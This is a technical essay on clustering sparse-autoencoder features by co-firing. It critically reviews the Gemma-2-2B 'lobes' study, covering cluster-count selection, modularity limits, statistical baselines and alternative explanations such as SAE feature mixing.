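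If the groups have no links between them, the number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) reviews a proof that when a closely related measure of the gap is large enough, the lowest eigenvectors nearly match the best groups and k-means misplaces few nodes.

The gap is least helpful when the number of groups is unclear. Von Luxburg drew points from four bell-shaped clusters on a line. There was a clear jump after the fourth eigenvalue when the clusters were narrow, but it became harder to see as they widened and disappeared once they overlapped heavily. Features whose themes blend into one another, like those around the inner-conflict feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, might well produce a list of eigenvalues with no clear jump.

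Tibshirani, Walther and Hastie (2001), in *Estimating the number of clusters in a data set*, proposed the gap statistic, which works with any clustering algorithm. It starts from the dispersion $W_k$, which measures how far points lie from the centres of their groups when there are *k* groups. Dispersion tends to fall as *k* rises even if the data have no clusters, so the method compares the fall with the one in simulated data without clusters:

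$$\text{Gap}(k) = \mathbb{E}^{*}[\log W_k] - \log W_k$$

The first term of the gap statistic is the average of log *W* over the simulated datasets. If the simulated points lie evenly along a line, cutting the line in half reduces *W*, the sum of squared distances, to a quarter, so log *W* falls by 1.39 even though there are no clusters. If the same cut reduces *W* for the real data to a twentieth, log *W* falls by 3.00. The gap statistic therefore rises by 1.61 between one group and two, which is evidence for the split. The usual rule picks the smallest number of groups, *k*, whose gap is at least as large as the next one, after allowing for simulation error. The rule can pick one group, which many other methods cannot do.

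The result depends on the simulated data used for comparison. Features easily appear more clustered than evenly scattered points, because they differ in how often they fire and their affinities reflect the mix of documents in the corpus. A large gap relative to such points may show only that the features aren't evenly scattered, which would also be true if they formed a single long, curved cloud.

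Stability can also guide the choice of how many groups to use. A researcher draws a new sample of documents, recalculates the affinities and the groups, and uses the adjusted Rand index to compare the new grouping with the original. The sample should consist of whole documents, because blocks from one document resemble each other and would make the result look more stable than it is. If all the true affinities were 0.9, sampling noise would determine the split, which would probably change from sample to sample. Rerunning the algorithm on the same affinities is a weaker test, because the software may break ties the same way each time.

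A stable grouping can still be arbitrary. An algorithm asked to divide a long, continuous cloud of points in two will probably cut it near the middle every time. It also helps to check which features stay together across runs. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) discusses such sets of nodes, called "constant communities", and notes that their share of the nodes varies between networks. If 60% of a dictionary's features stay in the same groups on every run and the rest move around, the stable groups may be worth naming even if the full partition is not.

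### When the number of groups depends on the size of the graph

Modularity, the most popular score in network science, seems to make the choice unnecessary. For each group, it compares the share of all links that fall inside the group with the share expected if links were placed at random while every node kept its degree:

$$Q = \sum_s \left[ \frac{l_s}{L} - \left(\frac{d_s}{2L}\right)^2 \right]$$

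Here $l_s$ is the number of links inside group *s*, $d_s$ is the total degree of its members, and *L* is now the number of links in the whole graph. The best grouping has the highest *Q*, however many groups it has.

Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, showed that choosing the division with the highest modularity can merge groups that should stay separate. Their example has 30 cliques, each a set of five nodes that all link to one another, with single links joining the cliques into a ring. The obvious division into 30 groups has a modularity of 0.876, but merging neighbouring cliques into 15 pairs raises it to 0.888.

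Merging two groups raises modularity whenever they share more links than expected at random. Each clique has a total degree of 22 and the graph has 330 links, so the expected number of links between two cliques is 22 × 22/660, or about 0.73. The single real link between them exceeds that, so merging them raises modularity. With only 20 cliques, the expected number would be 1.1, and the same cliques would stay separate.

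For features, this would mean that two well-defined groups could merge because a larger dictionary added unrelated features elsewhere. CPM avoids this problem because the density of links between two neighbouring cliques is 0.04, so it merges them only if γ is below 0.04, no matter how many cliques are in the ring. *From Leiden to Pleasure Island* (2025) restates the general property that if you cut some of the groups out of the graph and run the method on them alone, the same grouping is still optimal.

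A score without a resolution limit still requires someone to choose γ. In *Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach*, Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues studied a related score with an adjustable resolution and knew of no principle for choosing that resolution in advance. They added that a single global criterion seemed unable to find all the groups when group sizes vary widely. Feature groups could easily vary that much, since one might hold seven weekday features and another thousands of features for code.

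The resolution limit also depends on how the graph treats weak links. *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) considers cliques like those in the ring, but links each one to every other, keeping the total weight between cliques the same. In that graph, merging cliques never increases modularity. A graph that keeps all the small positive affinities may therefore be less affected by this limit than one that keeps only the strongest.

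### Many groupings with almost the same score

Good and colleagues found that the problem is more general, and that even a network with clear structure can have many groupings with close to the maximum modularity. In a ring of 24 five-node cliques, treating each clique as its own group gives a modularity of 0.8674, and grouping neighbouring cliques in pairs gives 0.8712. Many other combinations of neighbouring cliques also score close to the maximum, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of cliques. In a chain of 24 cliques, each of the 23 connecting links can lie either inside a group or between two groups, so there are 2²³, or about 8.4 million, groupings that keep every clique whole. Poor mergers also lower modularity only slightly, by at most 0.005 when two of 20 equal groups are merged.

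High-scoring groupings of the same network can disagree mainly about their largest groups, the ones a researcher would be most likely to name. Good and colleagues tested this on the 482-node metabolic network of *Treponema pallidum*, the bacterium that causes syphilis. They collected high-scoring groupings, kept the nine largest groups in each and merged the rest into one. If the groupings had differed mostly in their small groups, merging those groups should have sharply reduced the average distance between groupings. The distance fell by 0.05%, compared with 13% for a random network with the same node degrees.

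These results are about modularity, but Good and colleagues expect other scores to behave similarly. The same may not be true of a particular feature graph, but this is easy to check by collecting several high-scoring groupings and measuring how well they agree.

### Labels are not the true answer

Even if one grouping clearly scored best, it might not be the only meaningful one. Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016), in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*, use the example of a karate club whose 34 members split into two factions. Researchers often test algorithms by whether they recover these factions from records of who socialised with whom. Under one standard statistical model, however, dividing the members into leaders and followers fits better than dividing them by faction. A version that corrects for how many links each person has favours a grouping closer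 to the factions. Correcting for the number of links, which is important when measuring affinities, can therefore also determine which of two reasonable groupings a method finds.

Peel and colleagues prove that the grouping that produced a network can't be identified from its links alone, because processes with different true groups can generate exactly the same links. So no clustering algorithm can determine from the affinities alone whether strong links among code features come from how the model processes code or from the mix of documents in the corpus.

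Peel and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem, that every clustering method is equally accurate when averaged over all possible problems. But that average includes problems nobody will ever face, and they accept that some methods can be better for a restricted class of problems. Someone arguing that a method suits SAE features would need a reason to think that its assumptions fit those features.

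Comparing the groups with labels known in advance may not show whether the grouping is right either. For features, the obvious labels are document types such as code, chat or scientific papers. If the groups don't match them, the algorithm may have failed, but it's also possible that document type has little to do with how the features are related, that the groups reflect something else, such as language or formality, or that there are no groups at all. Mismatches are common in other fields. *Community detection in networks* (2014) compared the groups found by several popular algorithms with known categories in a collection of real networks and found a poor match for every algorithm.

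A good match shows that the groups and the labels are related. It can't show that the labels are the right way to divide the features, or rule out that another grouping would match a different set of labels equally well. It is also much weaker evidence if the researcher tried several affinities or numbers of groups and kept whichever matched best.

### What to report

Someone who wants others to be able to judge a grouping should report at least:

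- the layer, dictionary, corpus, firing threshold and block length, along with the affinity and the treatment of negative and weak values;
- the algorithm, its settings and random seeds, and every number of groups or resolution tried, including those that gave unattractive results;
- the eigenvalues or gap statistic, with one group among the options;
- the size of each group, and how many features fit their group poorly;
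- how well groupings from different samples of documents agree, and which features stay together;
- the best alternative groupings, their scores and how they differ in the largest groups;
- whether the labels used to name the groups also helped to choose them.

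## The code, dialogue and scientific-text groups in Gemma-2-2B

Li and colleagues posted their study in October 2024 and published it in the journal *Entropy* in March 2025. They looked for structure among SAE features at three scales, which they call "atom", "brain" and "galaxy". At the "brain" scale, where the lobes appear, they tested whether features that fire on the same documents also point in similar directions. They did not ablate the lobes, so the study provides no direct evidence about what the lobes do for the model.

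### From 50,000 documents to two or three lobes

The dictionary comes from the GemmaScope collection and covers the residual stream at layer 12, near the middle of Gemma-2-2B. It has about 16,000 features, an average of 41 of which are active on each token. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of varied text for training language models. They took one stretch of up to 1,024 tokens from each document and cut it into 256-token blocks, which gives at most 200,000 blocks. They set the threshold for a feature to fire at 1.

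With 41 of 16,384 features active at a time, the average feature is active on 0.25% of tokens. If it fired at random, it would appear in about 47% of blocks, so it is sensible to use a measure that corrects for frequency, such as phi.

Li and colleagues ran the spectral clustering with the default settings in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. They did not use the decoder directions in this step.

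With the number of groups set to two, spectral clustering split the dictionary of features into roughly equal halves, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three groups, the code and mathematics group stayed mostly the same, and the English group split in two. One part was more active on short messages and dialogue, such as chat comments and parliamentary proceedings, and the other on long scientific papers. Spectral clustering doesn't have to produce nested groups as their number increases, so the stability of the code group is mildly encouraging. The code group also appeared with all five measures of co-firing, including those that common features distort.

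It may seem odd that half of a general-purpose dictionary should be about code and mathematics. But a feature doesn't need to be *about* code to end up in the code lobe. Imagine a corpus that is half code and half chat, and two features that each fire in 60% of the code blocks and 40% of the chat blocks. Within each type of text, the two fire independently. Each appears in 50% of all blocks, so chance predicts that they will share 25%. They actually share

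$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.6 \times 0.6) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.4 \times 0.4) = 0.26$$

which gives a phi of 0.04. If one feature leans towards code and the other equally towards chat, phi is −0.04. These values are tiny, but with 200,000 independent blocks the noise in phi would be only about 0.002. (Blocks from one document resemble each other, so the real noise is larger.) A clustering algorithm can therefore sort a whole dictionary by slight preferences for one type of document. "The code lobe" is best read as the features that fire relatively more often on code and mathematics, many of which may also fire on ordinary prose.

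The groups may also be equal in size partly because the default routine uses a normalised Laplacian, which favours groups with similar total affinity. Li and colleagues don't report the eigenvalues of the affinity graph, which might have indicated whether two or three groups fit the data better than one or ten. They present the partitions into two and three groups as worth looking at, but don't argue that either number is correct.

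### How the lobes got their names

To find out what each lobe specialises in, Li and colleagues ran 10,000 documents from The Pile through the model, again cutting them into blocks of 256 tokens. For each block, they calculated the proportion of each lobe's features that fired and recorded the lobe with the highest proportion. Each document in The Pile is labelled with the subset it comes from, so they could count how often each lobe came first on each type of document.

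Comparing the proportion of each lobe's features that fire keeps a lobe from ranking first for a block just because it is large. If 2,400 of 8,000 features fire in one lobe and 1,400 of 4,000 fire in another, the smaller lobe ranks first, with 35% against 30%.

The procedure records which lobe has the largest share of its features active in each block, but not by how much. A block in which 35% of one lobe's features fire and 34% of another's counts the same as one with 35% and 10%. The code lobe could therefore rank first in nearly every block of some type of document without containing nearly all the features active there. A lobe with many common features also has an advantage on every kind of text, so the useful comparison is whether a lobe ranks first more often on some types of document than on others. Li and colleagues read their results this way, describing the code lobe as "disproportionately"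 active on code and mathematics, and the other two as *more* active on dialogue or on scientific papers.

The names therefore summarize the kinds of documents on which each lobe is more active than the others, and choosing them didn't require reading the thousands of features in each lobe. "Short text and dialogue" is the least precise of the three. Chat comments and parliamentary proceedings both record people addressing one another, but a speech in parliament can be long and formal. Another researcher might have given this lobe the name "spoken language" based on the same counts.

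The lobes match types of document, although the clustering algorithm did not use the document names and so did not fit the groups to them. However, some difference by document type was almost guaranteed, because the affinities came from blocks of those same kinds of document.

The first split separated code and mathematics from English prose, which suggests that this is the largest contrast in how the features fire across The Pile. It could instead have separated formal from informal writing, or one human language from another. A corpus with less code might well have given a different first split.

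### The less expected finding

Features that fire together, like those in a lobe, don't necessarily point in similar directions, as Elhage and colleagues showed with a toy network. The superposition hypothesis explains how so many features can fit in a model's activation space, but Mendel (2024) argues in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* that it doesn't explain where they lie relative to one another.

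The algorithm found the lobes without any information about direction, so if they occupy different regions of the activation space, that is a finding about the dictionary and not a product of the method. Li and colleagues set out to test whether they do, against the null hypothesis that features which fire together are spread uniformly through the space.

### Why a picture isn't enough

Li and colleagues' first piece of evidence is a map drawn with t-SNE, an algorithm that makes flat pictures of high-dimensional data. Every feature is a point coloured by its lobe, and the colours form visible regions.

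For each feature, t-SNE turns the distances to all the other features into probabilities, and gives nearly all of the probability to the closest neighbours. It does something similar for the points on the page, then moves those points around until the two sets of probabilities agree as well as possible. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability for a pair of features in the original space and $q_{ij}$ the one on the page, the algorithm tries to minimise

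$$\sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \ln \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

A pair with a large $p_{ij}$ and a small $q_{ij}$, meaning close neighbours that the map places far apart, adds a lot to this sum. Placing two unrelated features side by side adds much less. As a result, t-SNE is fairly good at keeping neighbours together, but the sizes of clumps on the map and the distances between them may mean very little.

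No flat map could do much better. Unrelated features have nearly perpendicular directions, so if each direction has length 1, the endpoints of thousands of them are all about 1.41 apart. On a plane, at most three points can be equally far apart, so any flat map has to place some of these features closer together than others. Which ones end up closer depends partly on the random starting positions and on a setting for how many neighbours to consider. UMAP has the same basic problem, so it matters that Bricken and colleagues also checked the angles behind their early maps.

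The lobe map still gives some evidence that co-firing is related to decoder direction. It positions features by decoder direction and colours them by co-firing, so the colours would be evenly mixed if the two were unrelated. But a reader can't judge the strength of the relationship by eye. Features that fire more often get larger points, so a minority of common features fill much of the map and can hide rare ones of another colour around them. A border between two colours also doesn't imply a gap, because cutting one continuous cloud in half and colouring the halves would produce a border too.

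### First test: comparing two groupings

Li and colleagues therefore measured the match in the original space in two ways. In the first, they ran spectral clustering again, using the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the affinity. Each feature then had one label from co-firing and one from direction, and they checked how well the two sets of labels agreed.

Their measure of agreement starts from mutual information. Let $p_{ab}$ be the share of features that are in co-firing group *a* and direction group *b*, and let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the shares in each group overall. Then

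$$I = \sum_{a,b} p_{ab} \ln \frac{p_{ab}}{p_a\, p_b}$$

The mutual information is zero if a feature's lobe doesn't help predict its direction group, and highest when the two groupings are identical.

Two groupings made at random will agree slightly by accident, and they agree more when there are many small groups. *Adjusted* mutual information, or AMI, removes the part that chance would produce and rescales the rest:

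$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - \mathbb{E}[I]}{\frac{1}{2}(H_{\text{fire}} + H_{\text{dir}}) - \mathbb{E}[I]}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average mutual information for random groupings with the same group sizes. Each *H* is the entropy of one grouping, $-\sum p \ln p$ over its groups, which measures the information in its labels. AMI is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

AMI can be low even when a relationship is easy to notice. For example, suppose co-firing splits 1,000 features into two groups of 500, and direction also splits them into two groups of 500. If the two splits were unrelated, each of the four combinations would hold about 250 features. If instead the two matching combinations hold 300 each and the other two hold 200 each, 60% of the features are in matching groups, but AMI is only about 0.03.

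Li and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the direction labels among the features and recalculated AMI to see what chance alone would give. The real score was 954 standard deviations above the average for the shuffled labels.

The AMI score was small, even though it was 954 standard deviations above chance. The study doesn't give the exact value, but the axis of its graph is labelled only up to 0.06. A rough calculation agrees with the graph. If both groupings divide the 16,384 features into two equal halves, shuffling the labels gives AMI scores with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, and 954 times that is 0.059. At that score, about 64% of features would be in matching groups, compared with 50% by chance.

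The match is therefore modest but far too strong to be an accident. The standard deviation is small because there are so many features. With a tenth as many, the same 64% would be only about 95 standard deviations above chance.

### Second test: predicting the lobe from the direction

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to predict a feature's lobe from its decoder direction *d*. With two lobes, the classifier learns a weight for each of the direction's 2,304 numbers, along with a constant *c*, and calculates

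$$P(\text{first lobe}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot d + c)}}$$

The classifier assigns a feature to the first lobe if the predicted probability that it belongs there is above one half. It fits a flat boundary through the activation space that separates the two lobes' features as well as possible.

A classifier with more than 2,000 adjustable weights can fit a lot of noise, so Li and colleagues trained it on 80% of the features and tested it on the other 20%, about 3,300. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the share of features classified correctly in each lobe, averaged over the lobes. A classifier can't score well on this measure by always guessing the larger lobe. If that lobe held 90% of the features, guessing it every time would be right 90% of the time, but the balanced accuracy would be 50%.

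As a baseline, Li and colleagues replaced every feature's decoder direction with a random one of the same length, kept the lobe labels, and trained new classifiers. The classifier trained on the real directions scored 74 standard deviations higher than those trained on the random directions.

Li and colleagues again give no exact score, and the caption in the October 2024 version leaves out how many lobes they used. The graph's axis is labelled from 0.5 to 0.8. Random directions should give a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 with two lobes and 0.33 with three, so the test almost certainly used two. The score for the real directions appears to be around 0.8, which would mean that direction alone predicts the lobe of roughly four features in five.

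A classifier can get 80% even though the two groupings agree on only about 64%, because the tests measure different things. Clustering by cosine similarity finds the strongest division of the directions, which may not be the division between code and English. The classifier is given the lobe labels and only has to find a boundary that separates them, so it can give a low weight to anything irrelevant. Li and colleagues found an irrelevant factor of this kind in their atom-scale work, where word length was the largest source of variation when they compared the model's activations for pairs of related words. If something similar affects the decoder directions at layer 12, it would distort the cosine groups more than the classifier's results.

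I'd put more weight on the accuracy of about 80% than on either count of standard deviations, because it measures how well a feature's direction predicts its lobe. It also rules out lobes scattered evenly through the space. But it isn't evidence of a gap between clusters, because a flat boundary can divide a continuous cloud of features just as well as it divides two separate clusters.

Li and colleagues conclude that the lobes are "real and not a statistical fluke", which is fair if "real" means that co-firing and direction are related. But both baselines assume that the two are completely unrelated, so they don't rule out less dramatic explanations for the relationship. For example, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the AI interpretability company Goodfire, describes individual features that each capture part of one curved structure.

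The figures of 954 and 74 standard deviations also both come from phi, which gave the best match with direction of the five measures. Picking the best of five can't explain results that far from chance, but it may make the match look somewhat stronger than it would have with a measure chosen in advance.

Li and colleagues compared the five measures over a range of group numbers, up to about a thousand. Their graphs have axes labelled up to 0.2 for AMI and 0.75 for balanced accuracy. Accuracies for different numbers of groups are hard to compare because guessing gives 50% with two groups but only 1% with a hundred. The abstract limits the match between co-firing and direction to groups "at coarse enough scale", so it may not hold for small, specific groups like the weekday features.

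### One layer of one model

Pairs of features with similar directions tend to have higher phi coefficients, though this link is weaker at layer 0 than at layer 12. Li and colleagues tested this without clustering, by taking the *k*-th closest feature to every feature by cosine similarity, for several values of *k*, and calculating phi for each pair. As a baseline, they did the same with a randomly chosen partner.

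This comparison is useful because it doesn't depend on the number of groups or on forcing every feature into one. The weaker result at layer 0 makes some sense, because many features there stand for single tokens, and two tokens can be similar without appearing in the same passages. For example, the British and American spellings of a word rarely appear together because most writers stick to one.

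The main lobe results, however, come from a single layer, which may be a favourable one. In their galaxy-scale work, Li and colleagues calculated the variance of the decoder directions along each of the 100 most important dimensions of the space. Ranked in decreasing order, the variances fall roughly as a power law, with a slope of −0.47 at layer 12, compared with −0.24 at layer 0 and −0.25 at layer 24. Relatively few dimensions therefore account for much of the variation in the middle of the model. A separate estimate, based on the distances between neighbouring features, also found the strongest clustering in the middle layers. Li and colleagues leave open whether the lobes are related to this pattern. If they are, the match between lobes and directions would probably be weaker towards either end of the model.

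The lobes also come from one dictionary. GemmaScope has others for the same layer, including one with 176 active features per token that Li and colleagues used elsewhere in the study. A different dictionary could contain different features, though not necessarily very different ones. *Position* (2025), which urges researchers to measure how consistent dictionaries are, reports a consistency score of 0.80 for SAEs that keep only the *k* largest activations. GemmaScope's SAEs instead learn a threshold for each feature, so that score may not apply to them.

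Li and colleagues report lobes only for Gemma-2-2B, although they used dictionaries for the larger Gemma-2-9B in parts of their work. They also acknowledge that they describe the structure but don't explain why it forms.

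## What the statistical tests show and what else could explain the match

Li and colleagues compared the lobes with two baselines in which a feature's direction is unrelated to its lobe. The real dictionary is 954 standard deviations from one baseline and 74 from the other, so direction and co-firing are certainly related. But many arrangements of features would produce a relationship that strong, including some with no separate groups.

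### What each baseline rules out

Shuffling the direction labels doesn't change the size of any group, so the first baseline rules out group sizes alone as the reason the two groupings agree.

The random directions in the second baseline rule out the possibility that a classifier with more than 2,000 adjustable weights would do as well with any set of directions. However, random directions not only lack a connection to the lobes but also spread evenly through the space, whereas the real ones vary much more along some dimensions than others. A cleaner baseline would give each feature the direction of some other feature, which would break the connection but keep the uneven spread. The result would probably be similar, because no classifier can predict labels from directions unrelated to them.

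Neither baseline represents a dictionary in which co-firing and direction are related but change gradually from one feature to the next.

### A continuum that passes both tests

Imagine 1,000 features spread evenly along a scale from casual to formal writing, with feature 1 for slang and feature 1,000 for the language of contracts. Each block of text has a position on the scale and activates the 200 features nearest to it. Each feature's direction is turned 0.09 degrees from the one before, so the first and last directions are about 90 degrees apart.

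If a researcher asks for two groups, spectral clustering will cut the scale near the middle, whether it groups features by co-firing or by direction. The two groupings will agree almost perfectly, with an adjusted mutual information close to 1, about 980 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. A classifier will predict a feature's lobe from its direction with almost 100% accuracy.

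These features pass both tests more convincingly than Gemma-2-2B's do, but there is no gap on the scale. Features 500 and 501 are in different lobes even though they fire together nearly every time and point in almost the same direction, and feature 500 shares a lobe with feature 1, with which it never fires.

Real directions are much noisier than this. Adding a random component to each one would lower both scores, but it wouldn't create a gap.

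### A lobe made from one weak direction

In a second invented example, half the features in a 2,304-dimensional space belong to a code group. Each member's direction has a component of 0.2 along one shared direction *u*, and the rest is random:

$$d_i = 0.2\,u + \sqrt{0.96}\;r_i$$

Here $r_i$ is a random direction perpendicular to *u*. The directions of the other features are completely random.

The average cosine similarity between two members is 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. Cosines between random directions in this space have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}$, or about 0.021, so a typical pair of members is hard to tell apart from a random pair. But each member has a component of 0.2 along *u*, which is nearly 10 standard deviations from the average for a random direction. A classifier with a boundary at 0.1 along *u* will sort almost every feature correctly.

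A classifier can find *u* because the shared parts add up over thousands of features while the random parts mostly cancel. It could do so even if the shared component were much smaller than 0.2. By a rough calculation, about 0.04 would be enough for 80% accuracy, which is roughly what Li and colleagues seem to have found. The average cosine between members would then be below 0.002.

A single faint "this is code" direction could therefore account for all of the classifier's success. In that case, the members of the group would have nothing else in common, and it would be misleading to say they occupy a region of the space. The shared direction could come from the model, the SAE or the text.

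### Why superposition alone isn't enough

In its simplest form, the superposition hypothesis gives no reason to expect either a continuum or a shared direction. Mendel argues this with a thought experiment in *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*. Suppose a researcher gives a colleague a plain-language description of every feature and a list of when each one fires. The colleague can then assign the features any nearly perpendicular directions and build a copy of the activation space in which the same features fire on the same text. If superposition fully explained the activation space, this copy would be as good as the original.

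Mendel argues that it would be worse, because the positions of features contain information too. In some models, the representations of the days of the week lie in order on a circle, and the colleague's copy would almost certainly lose that order. It would also lose the neighbourhoods of related features that appear on UMAP maps. Mendel thinks that this structure is probably important for the model's computations, and that explaining it will require either an addition to the superposition hypothesis or a different theory.

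The post also cautions that any good semantic space would have clusters, because people write many similar sentences. In a space where the distance between two sentences always matched the difference in their meaning, a sentence about blue boats would be close to sentences about other boats and other blue things. If training an SAE is a bit like clustering, its features could reflect those clusters even if the model doesn't use them as units.

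One reader objected that Mendel conceded too much by letting the researcher specify the correlations between features as well. The reader thought that the full set of correlations nearly determines the geometry and contains everything interesting about it. This objection looks stronger now that there is a worked-out account of how correlations could shape the geometry.

### Correlated features that the model stores close together

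Prieto and colleagues provide that account. Their autoencoder stores each word *i* as a direction $w_i$ and rebuilds its value $f_i$, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if not, as

$$\hat{f}_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\lVert w_i \rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

The first term is the word's own signal, and the sum is interference from the other words. When the words are unrelated, the interference is noise, and the autoencoder does best by keeping the dot products small and using a negative offset $b_i$ to push the remaining noise below zero, where the ReLU removes it. Interference from correlated words helps, as it did with "December" and "Christmas".

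The word "Beatles" is too rare to get a nearly independent direction, and the autoencoder could hardly rebuild it from a text containing no other words. But in 81% of the held-out samples that contained it, the surrounding words, such as the band members' surnames, improved the result.

Prieto and colleagues also explain why weight decay makes related words cluster more. Storing each of 10,000 words with a direction of length 1 gives a total squared weight of about 10,000. Projecting the same words onto the 200 most useful dimensions gives a total of only 200, so weight decay, which penalises large weights, favours this second solution, in which related words overlap.

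Not every word was stored this way. Prieto and colleagues test for this kind of sharing by checking whether a purely linear decoder can recover a word. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, such a decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words, but recovering another 4,073 required the ReLU. If language models behave similarly, the match between co-firing and direction should be strongest among common features, which anyone with the Gemma dictionary could check.

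Features for loops and error handling may lie close together because they often occur in the same text and overlapping them saves space in the model. The match would then be a real property of the model, but it would also appear in a model with no specialised machinery for code.

But co-occurrence can't explain all geometry. Prieto and colleagues also trained a small network to give the relative position of two cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver, using the 1,000 largest cities in the United States. Each pair appeared only once, so no two cities co-occurred more often than any others. The network's representations still contained a map. Linear readouts trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the rest. The network's accuracy fell from 98% to 93% when the researchers kept only the map's two directions and zeroed everything else, and to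 22% when they removed those two directions instead.

The map exists because the network needs the coordinates to do its task. Prieto and colleagues suggest using this difference as a test, because a layout that doesn't follow co-occurrence is more likely to be something the model computes with. The lobes follow co-occurrence, so their layout alone gives no reason to think the model computes with it.

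### Features that the SAE makes more alike

The shared direction could also exist only in the dictionary, not in the model. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) show how this can happen, using five artificial features whose true directions are all perpendicular. One feature tends to fire with each of the other four, which are otherwise unrelated, and on average two are active at a time. An SAE allowed an average of two active features learned the correct directions. One limited to an average of 1.8 mixed some of the first feature into the directions of the other four, even though it started from the correct directions.

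Those four features now share a direction, much like the code group in the invented example. When the first feature instead tended to be absent in the presence of the others, the SAE mixed a negative amount of it into each of them. Code features in a language model could likewise pick up a little of "code" and a little of "not conversation".

The SAE does this because it can't use enough features to represent everything in the activation, and blending things that usually occur together reduces the error. In a larger example, 11 of 50 features were active on average but the SAE could use only five. Its error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true directions under the same limit. Training therefore pushes an SAE away from the correct dictionary when the limit is too low.

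This could well have affected the Gemma lobes. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the layer that Li and colleagues used, and measured the average absolute cosine similarity between decoder directions, which should increase with mixing. The average was lowest at about 200 active features per token for one type of SAE, and at about 250 to 300 for the type used in GemmaScope. Li and colleagues' dictionary averages 41 active features per token.

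The curves can be flat over a wide range, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out settings that are clearly wrong, especially ones that are too low. Even so, 41 is far enough below 200 to make mixing a serious possibility. Repeating both tests with GemmaScope's dictionary that has 176 active features per token would be a simple check. If the match were much weaker with that dictionary, mixing would probably explain part of the original match.

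A dictionary with too few features in total causes a similar problem, which Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, also measured at layer 12. They added 64 new features to a trained SAE, continued training, and checked whether the old directions moved along the new ones more than along random ones. Such movement suggests that the old features had contained parts of the new ones. They found this movement at every size from 128 to 65,536 features, though it was much stronger at 4,096 and below. A dictionary of 16,384 features probably has some of this mixing, but less than a small one.

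A larger dictionary worsens a different problem, called absorption. An SAE may have a general feature for American cities that fails to fire on New York because a specific New York feature fires instead. The specific feature's decoder direction then includes the general feature's direction, so the SAE can still rebuild the activation. If features for loops, brackets and imports all absorbed a general code feature, each would include part of the general feature's direction. They might still fire in the same 256-token block as the general feature, because it would remain active on other tokens.

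Feature splitting could also strengthen the match. If an SAE divides base64 text among ten features with similar directions that fire in the same blocks, those ten will tend to be grouped together under both methods. They will also make the classifier look better, because with a random split into 80% training and 20% test data, a base64 feature in the test set will almost certainly resemble some in the training set, and that resemblance is enough to classify it. Keeping each group of similar features entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set would prevent this. The number of standard deviations is probably too high as well, since ten versions of one feature aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

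### Several features for one curved concept

An SAE can also split a single structure in the model into a group of related features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines concepts such as temperature, colour and years in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. As temperature changes, the model's activations move along a curve. SAE features are straight lines, so each one covers only part of the curve. Goodfire, the company where much of the team works, gives the example of one feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and another for extreme heat at the other.

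An SAE could represent the curve with a few features that together span the space it lies in. It could also split the curve into pieces and use a separate feature for each, which Bhalla and colleagues call shattering. They mostly found something in between, which they call dilution, where many features cover overlapping stretches of the curve.

This might explain some small groups, such as the weekday features, but it doesn't explain the match between co-firing and direction well. Features on different parts of a curve can point in very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues took three features each for colours, days and temperature, and compared five measures of similarity. Decoder cosine did not separate the three sets. One of the two measures that separated them most clearly was the probability that one feature fires given that another does. If most groups behaved like this, co-firing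 and direction would match poorly.

One member of the team that found the weekday circle reported the opposite in a comment on Mendel's post, writing that decoder cosine had worked for finding such groups in practice, while Jaccard similarity hadn't produced interesting clusters. But of the about 2,000 cosine clusters the team looked at in Mistral 7B, another open model, only the days of the week and the months of the year seemed clearly interesting. The two studies used different models and SAEs, and Bhalla and colleagues' comparison involved only nine features, so it's hard to say which result is more typical.

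Curves like these seem unlikely to be the main reason half a dictionary leans towards code. The whole range from code to conversation could still be one long, curved structure that thousands of features cover, in which case the lobes would be two halves of a continuum.

### Document type in every feature

A language model has to track what kind of text it is processing. The word "for" is likely to be followed by a variable name in a Python file, but not in a letter. Activations on code therefore probably share a component that marks the text as code, and the SAE has to reconstruct that component on every code token.

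If the SAE has a separate feature that fires whenever the component is present, the other features don't need to include it. If the SAE has no such feature, or if absorption switches that feature off on many tokens, the features that fire mostly on code will each have to supply some of the component. Document type would then affect both sides of the comparison by making code features fire in the same blocks and tilting their directions the same way.

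The direct evidence for this is thin, though the mixing experiments make it plausible. The closest evidence in the Gemma study comes from pairs of related words. Li and colleagues expected pairs like "man" and "woman" to form parallelograms with pairs like "king" and "queen", but unrelated properties such as word length distorted the shapes. The parallelograms became much clearer when they removed these properties using linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that separate known groups well compared with the variation inside each group. An equivalent test for the lobes would remove document type and see what remains.

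### Matching features for frequency

The simplest stricter control accounts for how often features fire, which limits how high phi can be and also seems to be related to feature direction. Li and colleagues sorted features by frequency in the dictionary with 176 active features per token, and those in the last third aligned more with the main dimensions of the model's activations.

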